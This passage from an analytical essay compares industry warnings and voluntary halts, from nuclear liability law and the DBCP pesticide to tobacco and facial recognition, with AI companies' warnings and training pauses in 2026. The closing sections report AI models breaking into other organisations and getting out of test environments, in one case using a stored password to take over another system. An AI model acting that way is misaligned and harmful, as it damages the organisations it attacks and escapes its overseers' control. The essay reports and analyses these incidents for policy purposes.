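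The Act also included safety measures. In 1956 the AEC had approved an experimental reactor between Detroit and Toledo and at first refused to give Anderson's committee its safety advisers' reports. Anderson objected, and he added clauses to the bill that gave the advisers a permanent legal role, made their reports public and required a hearing on each licence for a power reactor. The AEC had resisted all three changes but accepted them to get the indemnity. Holifield's proposal to forbid the AEC from licensing a reactor against its advisers' judgement failed overwhelmingly.

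Congress has since made the industry pay for nearly all of the cover. Amendments passed in 1975 require every reactor owner to contribute after a serious accident at any plant. By 1978, according to a Supreme Court opinion by Chief Justice Warren Burger, the owners of 63 reactors would have contributed $315 million after such an accident, private insurers $140 million and the government only $105 million. The government's share disappeared in the early 1980s as more reactors opened.

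Owners must now carry $500 million of insurance for each large plant. If an accident costs more than that, all owners would contribute up to about $166 million per reactor over several years, bringing the total to roughly $16 billion. The Act still caps liability. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that people generally asserted from the beginning that commercial nuclear power would need a cap. In 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, advised Congress to extend the Act for only ten years instead of the usual twenty. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021) attributes the shorter term mainly to the arrival of new reactor designs. In 2024 Congress extended the Act for about forty years, to the end of 2065.

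### Reasonable insurance or a subsidy

The best argument for the Act is that it helped potential victims as well as companies. Without it, people harmed by a catastrophe would have sued a company that might have gone bankrupt before it paid them all. The Act guaranteed them a fund much larger than most utilities could have provided. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the worst at an American nuclear plant, insurers paid about $71 million, and the government paid nothing under the indemnity.

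The indemnity was a subsidy if the government charged less than a fair price for it. The Bureau of the Budget argued in 1956 that giving the protection away would be a subsidy because it had value. The Act therefore charged $30 a year for every thousand kilowatts of heat a reactor could produce. The reactor in WASH-740 would have paid $15,000 a year for $500 million of cover. If the chance of an accident that used all the money was 1 in 100,000 a year, a fair price would have been $5,000, and the government was overcharging. If the chance was 1 in 10,000, a fair price would have been $50,000, and the government was subsidizing the reactor.

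Nobody knew the right figure in 1957. Insurers planned to charge Dresden $250,000 a year for the much smaller private layer, but promised to return much of the premiums after ten years if claims were low. Since then, the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima have released large amounts of radioactive material, in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. That is about one such accident per 10,000 reactor-years, though American regulators would not have licensed Chernobyl's design.

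The cap may also have made companies less careful. In 1977 a federal judge ruled for people living near two plants that Duke Power was building in the Carolinas (McMillan, 1977, *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission*). He held the cap unconstitutional, partly because it "tends to encourage irresponsibility" among builders and owners. The Supreme Court reversed his decision the next year. Burger wrote that the cap did not weaken the licensing process, and that a utility might suffer the largest losses if its reactor failed.

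Burger's argument is fairly convincing for utilities. One of Duke's plants cost about a billion dollars, so Duke has good reason to look after it. The argument is weaker for a manufacturer such as General Electric, which the Act also protects and which would lose future orders after an accident but not the plant. The cap also removes any financial reason to reduce the size of the very worst accidents, because a company's liability would be the same for a $20 billion disaster as for a $50 billion one, since both exceed the limit. Such sums are realistic. Compensation and clean-up outside the Fukushima plant have cost Japan several times $16 billion.

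Making all owners contribute probably helps correct this, because each now has a reason to care how the others run their plants. Good federal inspection also matters more than liability. But neither came from the companies' warning in the 1950s, when they asked Congress only to deal with the cost of an accident.

### Three engineers resign

WASH-740 had helped to justify indemnity, but opponents of nuclear power soon used it too. According to *Time*, the report's example of 3,400 deaths had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any other argument. The AEC's chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, called the report an "albatross around our necks", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. A 1964 attempt to update it produced worse results because reactors had become larger. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*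 gives the new figures as 45,000 deaths and $17 billion in damage. The AEC did not release the update's papers until 1973.

On 2 February 1976, three experienced managers, Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor, resigned from General Electric's nuclear division in San Jose, California, and said publicly that nuclear power was too dangerous to continue. Bridenbaugh had been working on a review of whether the containment on many of the company's older reactors could withstand the forces of an accident.

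The engineers testified before the Joint Committee on 18 February. Their main concern was the combined effect of design defects, construction mistakes and operator errors rather than any single fault. Together, they argued, these made a serious accident certain to happen somewhere eventually. General Electric answered that its reactors were safe and that the engineers had raised nothing new. The NRC said it already knew about the problems and was working on them, and it saw no reason to close the plants.

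These replies were probably accurate, but a known defect can still cause an accident. The NRC later required owners to strengthen the type of containment that Bridenbaugh had worried about, which shows that his concern was technically sound. He cannot take much credit for the requirement, because the NRC's review had begun before he resigned. Three years after the hearing, a reactor made by another company partly melted at Three Mile Island, though little radiation escaped.

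The engineers' sincerity was hard to doubt, since they gave up good careers for no obvious gain. However, they belonged to Creative Initiative, a movement whose members were campaigning for a California ballot measure against nuclear power, and their employer's defenders could present them as campaigners. People who sincerely think a technology is dangerous often join campaigns against it, so their membership is weak evidence about whether they were right.

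### Proposition 15 and the three state laws

The measure, Proposition 15, was already due for a vote in June 1976 when the engineers resigned. Unless the Price-Anderson Act's federal limit on liability ended within a year, California would allow no new nuclear plants and would hold existing ones to 60% of their licensed power. After five years, existing plants would have to cut their output further each year unless two-thirds of the legislature agreed that reactor safety systems worked and that the waste could be stored safely.

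Voters rejected it by about two to one on 8 June, after utilities and reactor companies spent heavily to defeat it. Six other states voted down similar measures that November. The engineers had drawn national attention in February but did not persuade most voters.

Five days before the California vote, Governor Jerry Brown signed three milder laws. One barred new nuclear plants that needed fuel reprocessing until the federal government had approved a way to do it. Another barred new plants until the federal government had approved a demonstrated method of permanently disposing of nuclear waste. The third delayed new plants for up to a year while the state studied building reactors underground. All three exempted plants that were already running or well under construction.

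The ballot measure influenced these laws much more than the engineers did. The bills grew out of long hearings that a state assembly committee held on Proposition 15 in the autumn of 1975. Legislators had to act before June, when voters might impose something stricter, and a milder law gave doubtful voters a reason to reject the proposition. The engineers may have made some legislators more willing to vote for the bills, but the hearings, the deadline and most of the pressure would have been the same if the engineers had kept their jobs.

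The laws also dealt with a different problem from the operator errors and weak containment the engineers had described. Only the federal government could regulate the radiation safety of reactors, so California could not ban a plant because it might melt down, but it could still refuse one that might become a bad investment, for instance because its waste had nowhere to go. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld the waste law on that economic ground. California has not approved a new nuclear power station since 1976, but the problems the engineers described had little to do with it.

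### Why Congress answered one warning and not the other

| | General Electric, 1954–57 | The three engineers, 1976 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who spoke | A senior executive, for the company | Managers who had just left it |
| The danger | An unlikely accident could bankrupt a company | A serious accident was certain eventually |
| The request | Protection from liability | An end to nuclear power |
| Who could grant it | Congress, with one law | Congress or the NRC; states only in part |
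| What they could withhold | The reactors themselves | Their own work |

Officials already wanted to give General Electric what it asked for. Atomic Energy Commission minutes from 1956 show that Commissioner Thomas Murray's major concern was whether the bill would remove every such obstacle to private reactors. The engineers, by contrast, asked the same government to abandon a technology it had promoted for over twenty years. Congress had also extended the Price-Anderson Act only weeks before the engineers resigned, so it had little wish to reopen the subject.

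General Electric also had far more leverage than its employees. If the company had stopped work, the Dresden plant would have been left unfinished. When three of its managers left, it replaced them and continued. Employees who warn about AI companies usually face the same problem.

General Electric completed the first four of the five steps from a warning to a useful rule. Officials believed that an accident could be ruinous, the threat to Dresden gave them a reason to act, Congress had the power to do so, and the law covered every reactor company. It failed mainly at the last step, because the law did much more to settle who would pay for an accident than to prevent one. The exception was Anderson's clauses, which the companies had not asked for.

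A company that threatens to stop unless the government acts should therefore be precise about what it wants. McCune asked for protection from liability, which Congress could provide without making any reactor safer. If he had refused to build near cities until independent engineers had tested the emergency systems at full scale, Congress could not have satisfied him with money alone. It might also have refused and looked for a company that asked for less.

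## What happens when one company stops and its rivals continue

When a company halts, its customers, like governments, can turn to other companies. On 11 August 1977, Dow Chemical stopped making DBCP, a pesticide that had left factory workers sterile. Shell stopped too. By 1978 a small Los Angeles company, Amvac, was selling DBCP to one of Dow's own customers. A common objection to halting alone is that rivals will fill the gap, and AI developers often raise it about their own industry. How much this matters depends on how easily rivals can expand and on what the government does in the meantime.

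### Sterility among DBCP workers

DBCP (dibromochloropropane) kills microscopic worms that attack the roots of pineapples, bananas and other crops. By 1958 Dow and Shell both had evidence that it damaged the testes of rats. *The pesticide DBCP and male infertility* reports that in Shell's tests, most male rats that breathed 10 ppm had testes half the normal size, and all those that breathed 20 ppm were sterile. Eula Bingham, who wrote the paper with Monforton, ran OSHA in 1977, so part of the account concerns her own decisions.

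The companies' scientists published their findings in 1961 and recommended keeping DBCP below 1 ppm in the air that workers breathed. The label told users only to avoid the vapour and did not mention testicular damage. When the Department of Agriculture questioned this, Shell argued that people could smell DBCP at 1.7 ppm and would notice if they were breathing too much. But 1.7 ppm was above the recommended limit, so a worker who relied on smell could exceed the limit without noticing.

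The 1961 paper also advised monitoring the health of exposed workers closely. Doctors examined some workers that year but did not check whether the men were fertile. As late as September 1977, a NIOSH document included advice to tell workers that physicians had not noticed such effects in 20 to 25 years of manufacture (NIOSH (1977)). This was weak reassurance because physicians had hardly looked for those effects.

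In July 1977, several men at Occidental Chemical's plant in Lathrop, California, told each other over lunch that they were worried about not having children. Their union arranged sperm counts for seven of them, and all the counts were zero or very low. NIOSH then studied 13 men in the production area and found that nine had no sperm and the other four had very little. The air they breathed contained less than half of the supposedly safe 1 ppm of DBCP, though they had probably absorbed more through their skin. At Dow's plant in Magnolia, Arkansas, half of the 106 men examined had low sperm counts or no sperm. NIOSH's *Health Hazard Evaluation Determination* (1978) confirmed that Lathrop workers who had handled DBCP were more likely to have abnormal counts than those who had not.

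Occidental stopped mixing DBCP at Lathrop as soon as doctors had confirmed workers' sterility, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Good Neighbor Policy*. *D.b.c.p*, a television programme from The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, reports that Dow's and Shell's halts also came after the workers' complaints. So the companies were responding to evidence that the union already had.

The union petitioned OSHA on 23 August, and OSHA used its emergency powers 17 days later. By March 1978 it had a permanent rule that prohibited skin or eye contact and limited exposure to 1 part per billion averaged over eight hours, a thousandth of what the companies' scientists had recommended (OSHA's *Substance Safety Data Sheet For DBCP*).

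The EPA, which regulated the pesticide's use on farms, moved almost as fast. It announced a conditional suspension on 8 September 1977 and in October suspended DBCP for 19 crops. Manufacturers could get relief if they restricted their product to certified applicators with respirators and protective clothing. Two years later the agency suspended nearly all remaining uses. These dates come from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order on Chemical Company Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2009), in a case that Nicaraguan banana workers brought against the manufacturers.

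OSHA would very likely have issued the same rule if Dow and Shell had kept producing, because it relied on the sperm counts and the animal studies. The halts may have made the rule easier to keep in place. DBCP's largest producers had already stopped making it, and nobody effectively challenged the standard, whereas the makers of PVC had sued over the vinyl chloride rule. It was also hard to argue against the DBCP rule when workers had become sterile. The National Peach Council tried, suggesting in a letter to Bingham that men who wanted no more children could volunteer for the work.

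Unlike the popcorn manufacturers' voluntary changes, the halts also did not weaken OSHA's case for an emergency rule. OSHA had much stronger evidence of harm from DBCP than it had in the popcorn case, and the companies had only stopped production, which they or anyone else could restart.

### Dow's contract with a banana company

Dow had promised to supply Castle & Cooke until the end of October 1979 with all the DBCP it needed for its plantations in Nicaragua and several other countries. Castle & Cooke owned Standard Fruit, which later became part of Dole. When Dow said it was halting shipments, Standard Fruit threatened to sue for breach of contract.

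Dow and Standard Fruit, Dole's predecessor, settled the dispute on 6 February 1978. Standard Fruit agreed to use the pesticide only outside the United States and to cover any losses Dow suffered from injuries. It then accepted about 500,000 gallons, including some that Dow had taken back from other customers, according to court papers described in the Los Angeles Times' *Dole must pay farmworkers $3.2 million*.

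A customer did hold Dow to its contract, as the common account says, but that account leaves out how much Dow helped. In October 1977, Dow measured DBCP vapour on Honduran plantations, and it later wrote detailed instructions for using the pesticide there. In December 1977, it revised a Castle & Cooke report on the benefits of DBCP for bananas and sent it to the EPA. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida had to read the evidence in the workers' favour at that stage of the case, and Dow denied any involvement in sales to Nicaragua. Still, if Dow had wanted only to escape its contract, it would have had no reason to help argue for continued use.

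Dow may have believed that respirators and gloves made the work safe, but CorpWatch's *Barren Justice* reports that Dow also told its customer it feared liability for exports. Standard Fruit's promise to pay removed that fear but left the danger in place, much as the Price-Anderson Act had done for reactor builders.

Standard Fruit had alternatives to DBCP. The campaign group Pesticide Action Network North America says that two of the three major banana companies in Central America switched to more expensive products in 1977. American law did not require Standard Fruit to do the same, because the EPA restricted DBCP's use in the United States but not its production for export. Shell also sold DBCP to growers in Ivory Coast until 1980, so neither large producer stopped completely. Plantations in Central America were still using the pesticide in 1985.

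Tens of thousands of plantation workers have since claimed that DBCP harmed them. In a 1997 case, some 26,000 workers shared a $41 million settlement, or about $1,500 each. It is hard to know how many claims were valid. In 2010 a California judge threw out a verdict against Dole because of what she called "massive fraud" on the court. She said the truth about who had worked on the farms might never be known (Los Angeles Times' *Judge throws out verdict awarding millions to Dole workers* (2010)). The fraud does not make the sperm counts from Lathrop and Magnolia any less reliable.

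### Amvac takes over

Amvac had made DBCP years earlier and given it up. In the late 1970s the company was deeply in debt. Miller (2007), in *Pesticide maker sees profit when others see risks*, shows from the company's board minutes and state records that Amvac resumed production after the EPA's suspension. It soon became the main American manufacturer, and it supplied Standard Fruit in 1978 and 1979. Its founder, Glenn Wintemute, later explained under oath that DBCP "was a product that was profitable".

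When a company stops selling a product, how much of its output rivals replace depends partly on how buyers and rivals respond to the higher price that follows. Suppose the company sold 30 of the 100 units in a market. If each $1 increase in the price makes buyers take 2 fewer units and rivals supply 4 more, the price has to rise by $5 before supply matches demand again. Rivals then replace 20 of the 30 missing units, and total sales fall by only 10.

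In general, rivals replace a fraction *s*/(*s* + *d*) of the lost output, where *s* is how much they increase output when the price rises by 1 and *d* is how much buyers cut their purchases for the same rise. If the rivals' factories are full and nobody can build another, *s* is zero and the halt removes all 30 units. If buyers cannot do without the product, *d* is close to zero and rivals replace nearly all the lost output.

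The EPA's restrictions had cut demand at home, which left a smaller market for Amvac to take over, so it turned to foreign plantations. Amvac almost certainly replaced only part of what Dow and Shell had sold, but some of its sales were in places where workers had less protection.

Amvac also took over defending DBCP. It was small and in debt, so it had much more reason to fight for the pesticide than Dow, which could afford to lose one product. When the EPA proposed a permanent ban in 1979, Wintemute disputed the government's tests at the hearings, and the company persuaded the agency to exempt Hawaiian pineapples. That exemption lasted until 1985, after DBCP had turned up in Hawaiian wells.

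The same thing happened with later products. *American Vanguard Corporation*, a history of Amvac's parent, describes how the company could "fill the vacuum" as competitors dropped out under tighter regulation. In January 1989 DuPont decided to stop making mevinphos, an insecticide that had poisoned many farm workers, and sold Amvac the exclusive rights. Amvac introduced it to apple orchards in Washington State in 1993, and by the end of that summer officials had documented 26 poisonings among orchard workers. The next year, after the EPA proposed a ban, Amvac withdrew mevinphos from the American market but kept selling it abroad.

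By the early 1990s, every American manufacturer of DDVP, an ingredient in household pest strips, had left the market except Amvac. Wintemute's son Eric, who by then ran the company, told Miller that "everybody bailed except us". In 1995 the EPA proposed banning all household uses of DDVP. Amvac submitted hundreds of pages of tests and threatened to sue individual officials. In 2006 the agency settled for smaller strips and new warnings.

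Amvac's defenders say it trains users and has invested in safer equipment, and the EPA denies that Amvac intimidated the agency. The cautious companies may also have been wrong about DDVP, since the EPA later downgraded the cancer risk. But when cautious companies leave first, regulators are left with those most willing to defend the product. A halt can therefore make the remaining industry harder to regulate, even if the industry shrinks.

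### Liggett breaks with the other cigarette makers

Liggett, the smallest of the five large American cigarette makers with less than 2% of the market, warned the public while it kept selling cigarettes. On 20 March 1997, it settled lawsuits with 22 states and acknowledged that smoking causes lung cancer, heart disease and emphysema, that nicotine is addictive, and that the industry had marketed to teenagers.

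Liggett also agreed to print on its packs that smoking is addictive and to pay the states a quarter of its pre-tax profits for 25 years. Most unusually, it agreed to hand over internal documents, including records of its meetings with other companies' lawyers. Its rivals immediately got a North Carolina court to block the release of papers they considered confidential.

Health officials learned nothing about smoking from the admission. The Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer and in 1988 that it was addictive. But in 1994 the chief executives of the large cigarette companies, including Liggett's, had told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Juries could now hear that one of those companies had changed its position.

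Three months after Liggett's settlement, on 20 June 1997, the larger companies and the state attorneys general announced a proposed national settlement. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, restrict their advertising and accept some regulation by the FDA. In return, they would be protected from class actions and from punitive damages for past conduct.

Liggett had ended the industry's united defence, and its documents could make trials riskier for the other companies. Both probably encouraged those companies to settle, but they were already in serious trouble. About 40 states had sued by June 1997, and newspapers had been publishing leaked papers from Brown & Williamson, another cigarette maker, since 1994. In April 1997 a federal judge had ruled that the FDA could regulate nicotine. The companies would most likely have negotiated without Liggett, though perhaps later or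 on better terms.

The June proposal needed an act of Congress, because the states could not take away other people's right to sue. Senator John McCain's bill raised the payments to $516 billion and gave the companies much less protection from lawsuits. The companies withdrew their support in April 1998 and paid for a large advertising campaign against the bill. On 17 June the bill's supporters won 57 votes in the Senate, three short of the 60 needed to end debate.

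The four largest companies then signed a contract with 46 states, which did not need Congress's approval. In the Master Settlement Agreement of November 1998, they agreed to pay the states about $206 billion over 25 years and to stop using billboards and cartoon characters in advertising. The agreement gave the FDA no power over tobacco, and in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that existing law gave it none either. Congress passed a law giving the agency that power in June 2009, twelve years after Liggett's admission. Philip Morris, the market leader, supported the law, while rivals complained that its limits on advertising would protect Philip Morris's lead. By then, Liggett's warning could have had only a remote influence on the law.

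Liggett gained a good deal. It had large debts, and one lost lawsuit might have bankrupted it. Its controlling owner, Bennett LeBow, had also been trying to force the much larger RJR Nabisco to break up. An earlier settlement with five states, in March 1996, had helped him argue that tobacco companies could limit their legal risks.

Liggett later joined the Master Settlement Agreement, under which it owed payments only on sales above about 1.65% of the national market. At a 2% share, it would pay on fewer than one pack in five, while its largest rivals paid on every pack. Liggett's parent company told investors that this gave Liggett a lasting cost advantage, and by 2023 Liggett's market share had passed 5%. The agreement offered similar terms to other small manufacturers that joined early, so the exemption was not simply a reward for honesty. In 2006 a federal judge found that the large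 companies had defrauded the public for decades, but she left Liggett out of her orders because it had broken with them in the 1990s.

Liggett gained from its admission, so the admission is poor evidence of remorse. The documents were useful whatever its motives, because lawyers could check them against other companies' files. Minnesota's lawsuit forced the industry to release far more, including millions of pages that Liggett did not have.

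### Facial recognition

In July 2018, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked Congress to regulate facial recognition, which his company sold. He warned that governments could use it to follow people everywhere and that it made more mistakes with some groups than with others. A few months earlier, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had published tests of programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong for up to 35% of darker-skinned women but for fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men.

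A company that asks for regulation may get a law that lets it keep selling its product. Congress held hearings on facial recognition but passed no law. Washington State adopted one in March 2020 with support from Microsoft, which employed the bill's sponsor in the state senate. The law let police use facial recognition if they published reports on it, allowed independent testing and, in most cases, got a warrant before tracking someone continuously. The American Civil Liberties Union wanted a moratorium, so it opposed the law.

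The three companies announced their halts in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. On 8 June IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. On 10 June Amazon stopped police use of its program, Rekognition, for one year, saying it hoped this would give Congress enough time to write rules. On 11 June Microsoft announced its own pause, to last until there was a national law.

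None of them gave up much. Microsoft said it was not selling facial recognition to American police departments at the time. Amazon had only a few known police customers, most prominently a sheriff's office in Oregon. The main suppliers all kept selling. They were specialists such as Japan's NEC and France's Idemia, along with Clearview AI, which had copied billions of photographs from websites without permission.

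Rivals therefore had almost no gap to fill. When the National Institute of Standards and Technology tested facial recognition in 2019, it received 189 algorithms from 99 developers. A software company can also serve another police force without building a factory, so *s* in the formula above is very large. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, after a false match. The software came from a contractor that used algorithms from NEC and another specialist. The June pauses affected neither supplier.

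Later that June, Democrats in Congress introduced a bill to stop federal agencies from using facial recognition. They reintroduced it in 2021 and 2023, but it never reached a floor vote. Congress had passed no law when Amazon's one-year pause ended, and the company extended the pause until further notice. The pause gave Congress little reason to hurry, because police could buy facial recognition from other companies. General Electric's threat in 1957 was more effective partly because Congress wanted the reactors.

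States and cities did more. Boston banned city use of the technology in June 2020, and that September Portland, Oregon, banned both city use and use by many private businesses. Vermont prohibited most police use that autumn, and Maine passed strict limits in 2021. In 2022, however, New Orleans loosened its ban, and Virginia relaxed a 2021 rule that required local police to get the legislature's approval to use the technology.

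San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019, more than a year before any of the three companies halted. The same campaigns, and then the protests, explain most of what followed, though the companies' announcements may have helped campaigners in these places.

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Since February 2025 it has prohibited companies from building face databases by indiscriminately copying images from the internet. It also bars police from identifying people in public places in real time, except for listed purposes such as finding a kidnap victim or preventing a terrorist attack. European officials had considered a temporary ban in a draft that leaked in January 2020, so they were working on the problem before the American pauses.

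The companies have since interpreted their promises in different ways. In 2023 IBM won a British government contract worth about £55 million for a biometric system that includes face matching, and argued that this was not the general-purpose product it had given up. In 2024 the US Justice Department listed an FBI project that used Rekognition, and Amazon said the project did not breach its pause. Microsoft, by contrast, barred American police that year from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition. The national law that Microsoft had originally set as its condition still did not exist five years later.

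### What rivals could and could not replace

| | DBCP | Liggett | Facial recognition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market share given up | Most American production | None | Very little of the police market |
| Ease of entry | Easy for a company that had made it before | Not tested, since Liggett kept selling | Very easy, with dozens of developers |
| Evidence others could use | Workers' sperm counts and animal studies | Internal documents and an admission | Little from the companies, more from outside researchers |
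| Binding national rule | Within weeks | After 12 years | None in the five years after the halts |

Regulation came fastest where companies gave up the most, but three cases are too few to show that one caused the other. OSHA and the EPA had legal power over DBCP before any company stopped making it. The FDA had to wait for Congress to give it power over cigarettes, and no federal agency had general authority over police use of facial recognition.

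A company's evidence probably mattered more than its market share. Amvac could replace Dow's pesticide, but OSHA still used the results from Dow's own workers in its rule. Liggett kept all its customers and still gave lawyers outside the company evidence they could use. When IBM left facial recognition, it sent Congress a letter that described its values and proposed police reforms. Records of its software's errors in police use, if it had any, would have been more useful to legislators, because they might have applied to NEC's and Clearview's software as well.

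A company that halts can also make it harder for rivals to replace it. DuPont could have kept the rights to mevinphos and refused to license anyone, but it sold them to a company that wanted to expand the chemical's use. Withholding works only while the company controls something that rivals need, such as a patent, a secret process or a specialised factory. The company also has to check its contracts before announcing a halt, since Dow found that a customer could insist on delivery.

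## AI companies' warnings and pauses, and how governments answered

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce misleading text. The danger was still speculative. Two graduate students released their own copy of the full model six months later, in August. OpenAI published the original in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. No government had restricted such models by then.

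The extinction statement of May 2023 had much better-known signatories, and a binding rule followed that October, when President Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs to the federal government. But ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject, and the White House had called in the heads of leading AI companies several weeks before the statement. The statement may have persuaded some officials to take extreme risks seriously, but the rule lasted only until January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order.

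Company leaders have kept issuing warnings. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company told prospective investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors still ordered about six times as many shares as the company offered, according to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*. Such a warning does a company very little harm. Investors can sue a company over a risk left out of its prospectus, so its lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can think of.

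### Withheld models and the June export order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills, and restricted who could use it. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a programmer critical of the company notes that an unauthorized group got access on the day of the announcement.

The restriction probably hurt Anthropic's business. The company told investors that it might have given up near-term revenue. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. Outsiders cannot check either claim, but they can see that a release is limited, because customers know whether they can buy the model.

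On 12 June, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and a later Mythos model, Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both entirely to comply, according to Fortune (2026), and the department lifted its order on 30 June. That month, the White House offered developers only the voluntary testing framework that Koonin describes. Export law let officials stop the two models quickly, but it is a poor tool for setting safety standards because it mainly governs which foreigners may receive a technology.

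Officials issued the order restricting a Mythos model two months after Anthropic had called an earlier one dangerous. Nobody outside the government can say how much the company's warning influenced the order and how much officials' own concerns did. Fortune describes an administration that was restricting and selectively releasing frontier models with few rules and little transparency. The Department of War was also in a separate dispute with Anthropic, which it had labelled a supply-chain risk.

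### Pauses after the summer's break-ins

In mid-July Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected an intruder in its systems. About a week later OpenAI announced that its AI had broken in, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Other companies soon reported similar incidents, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta and Google also disclosed break-ins by their models, though Google did so only after the Wall Street Journal asked.

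Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). At the start of September, Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Later that month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributed this pause to safety and security work and claimed a "real competitive cost". On 28 September OpenAI halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

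Unlike Merck, which withdrew Vioxx, the AI companies kept selling their existing models, and Anthropic released a new one, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra was probably the most expensive of these steps, because OpenAI had been about to sell it. But a company also has ordinary commercial reasons not to release a product that goes beyond its instructions.

Officials could learn more from the break-ins than from the pauses. Hugging Face had found the intruder itself, so officials did not have to rely on OpenAI's account, just as the sperm counts at Lathrop did not depend on Dow's. Even if OpenAI had never paused, officials could have examined who was attacked and how. By pausing, the companies also admitted that they did not trust their own controls enough to continue.

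Anthropic told investors that four of its models got out of their test environments because an outside testing partner had left internet access on (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*, 2026). The sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and in one, a model used a stored password to gain control of another organisation's system. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had deliberately tried to escape human oversight. Officials could treat these incidents as a contractor's mistake, which better procedures would prevent, or as a sign that a model will use whatever access it finds, which would call for much stricter rules.

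### Employees and executives ask for a slower pace

Some people in the industry had been asking for government help before the break-ins. In June, Anthropic said a pause would give policy-makers and researchers time to prepare, but that no company could manage the problem alone, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic AI Pause Sparks Alarm*.

In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter about automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately controlling the pace of this development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly endorsed the request but stressed that the signers were asking for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. Some signers wanted more, including Leo Gao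 of OpenAI, who compared the expected acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and called for coordination to slow down.

Unlike the three General Electric engineers, most of these employees did not have to give up their jobs. But there were more than a thousand of them, which made it hard for officials to dismiss them as a few disgruntled staff, and their request was much easier to grant than an end to their industry. In September the White House and China agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline fits the letter's request for international tools, but the summer's break-ins are an equally good explanation.

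Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September and summarised its three proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI. The United States would seek safety agreements with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. Anthropic committed only to the first proposal. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Altman agreed that the industry should slow down and Elon Musk supported the idea, but Trump was sceptical.

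On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House accord. It provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety, but it is voluntary, and Trump has described his approach as "self-policing". The accord came closer than any other official response in 2026 to what Amodei had asked for, and it followed his essay by only 17 days, so he may well have influenced its terms. But it also followed OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face by ten weeks, and the White House might have wanted a similar agreement after that summer regardless of what Amodei wrote.

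Democrats in Congress showed little sign of treating the accord as a substitute for a law, and were still drafting bills two months later.

### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. On 30 November, in the second part of his essay, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, and Anthropic could not have sold this one for some time anyway. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, both loosely described the postponement as a delayed release.

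Amodei said that the company would use the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from theft. According to the Associated Press report carried by the television station WPXI, no particular incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Amodei still called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The company itself would judge the evidence, as with DuPont's pledge on CFCs.

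The first of the four tests for a company's warning is what the company gave up. Anthropic gave up time rather than current sales. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $1.3 billion a week. If its next model would raise revenue by a tenth, a six-week delay would cost about $0.8 billion, which a company with $131 billion on hand could bear. The loss would be larger if customers left for a rival during the delay and did not come back.

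Amodei argued that six weeks is substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He has some support from METR, a nonprofit that studied Anthropic from the inside that autumn and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks brings about as much progress as twelve weeks did in 2025. But UA.News reports that Anthropic continued smaller experiments, which would recover part of the lost time.

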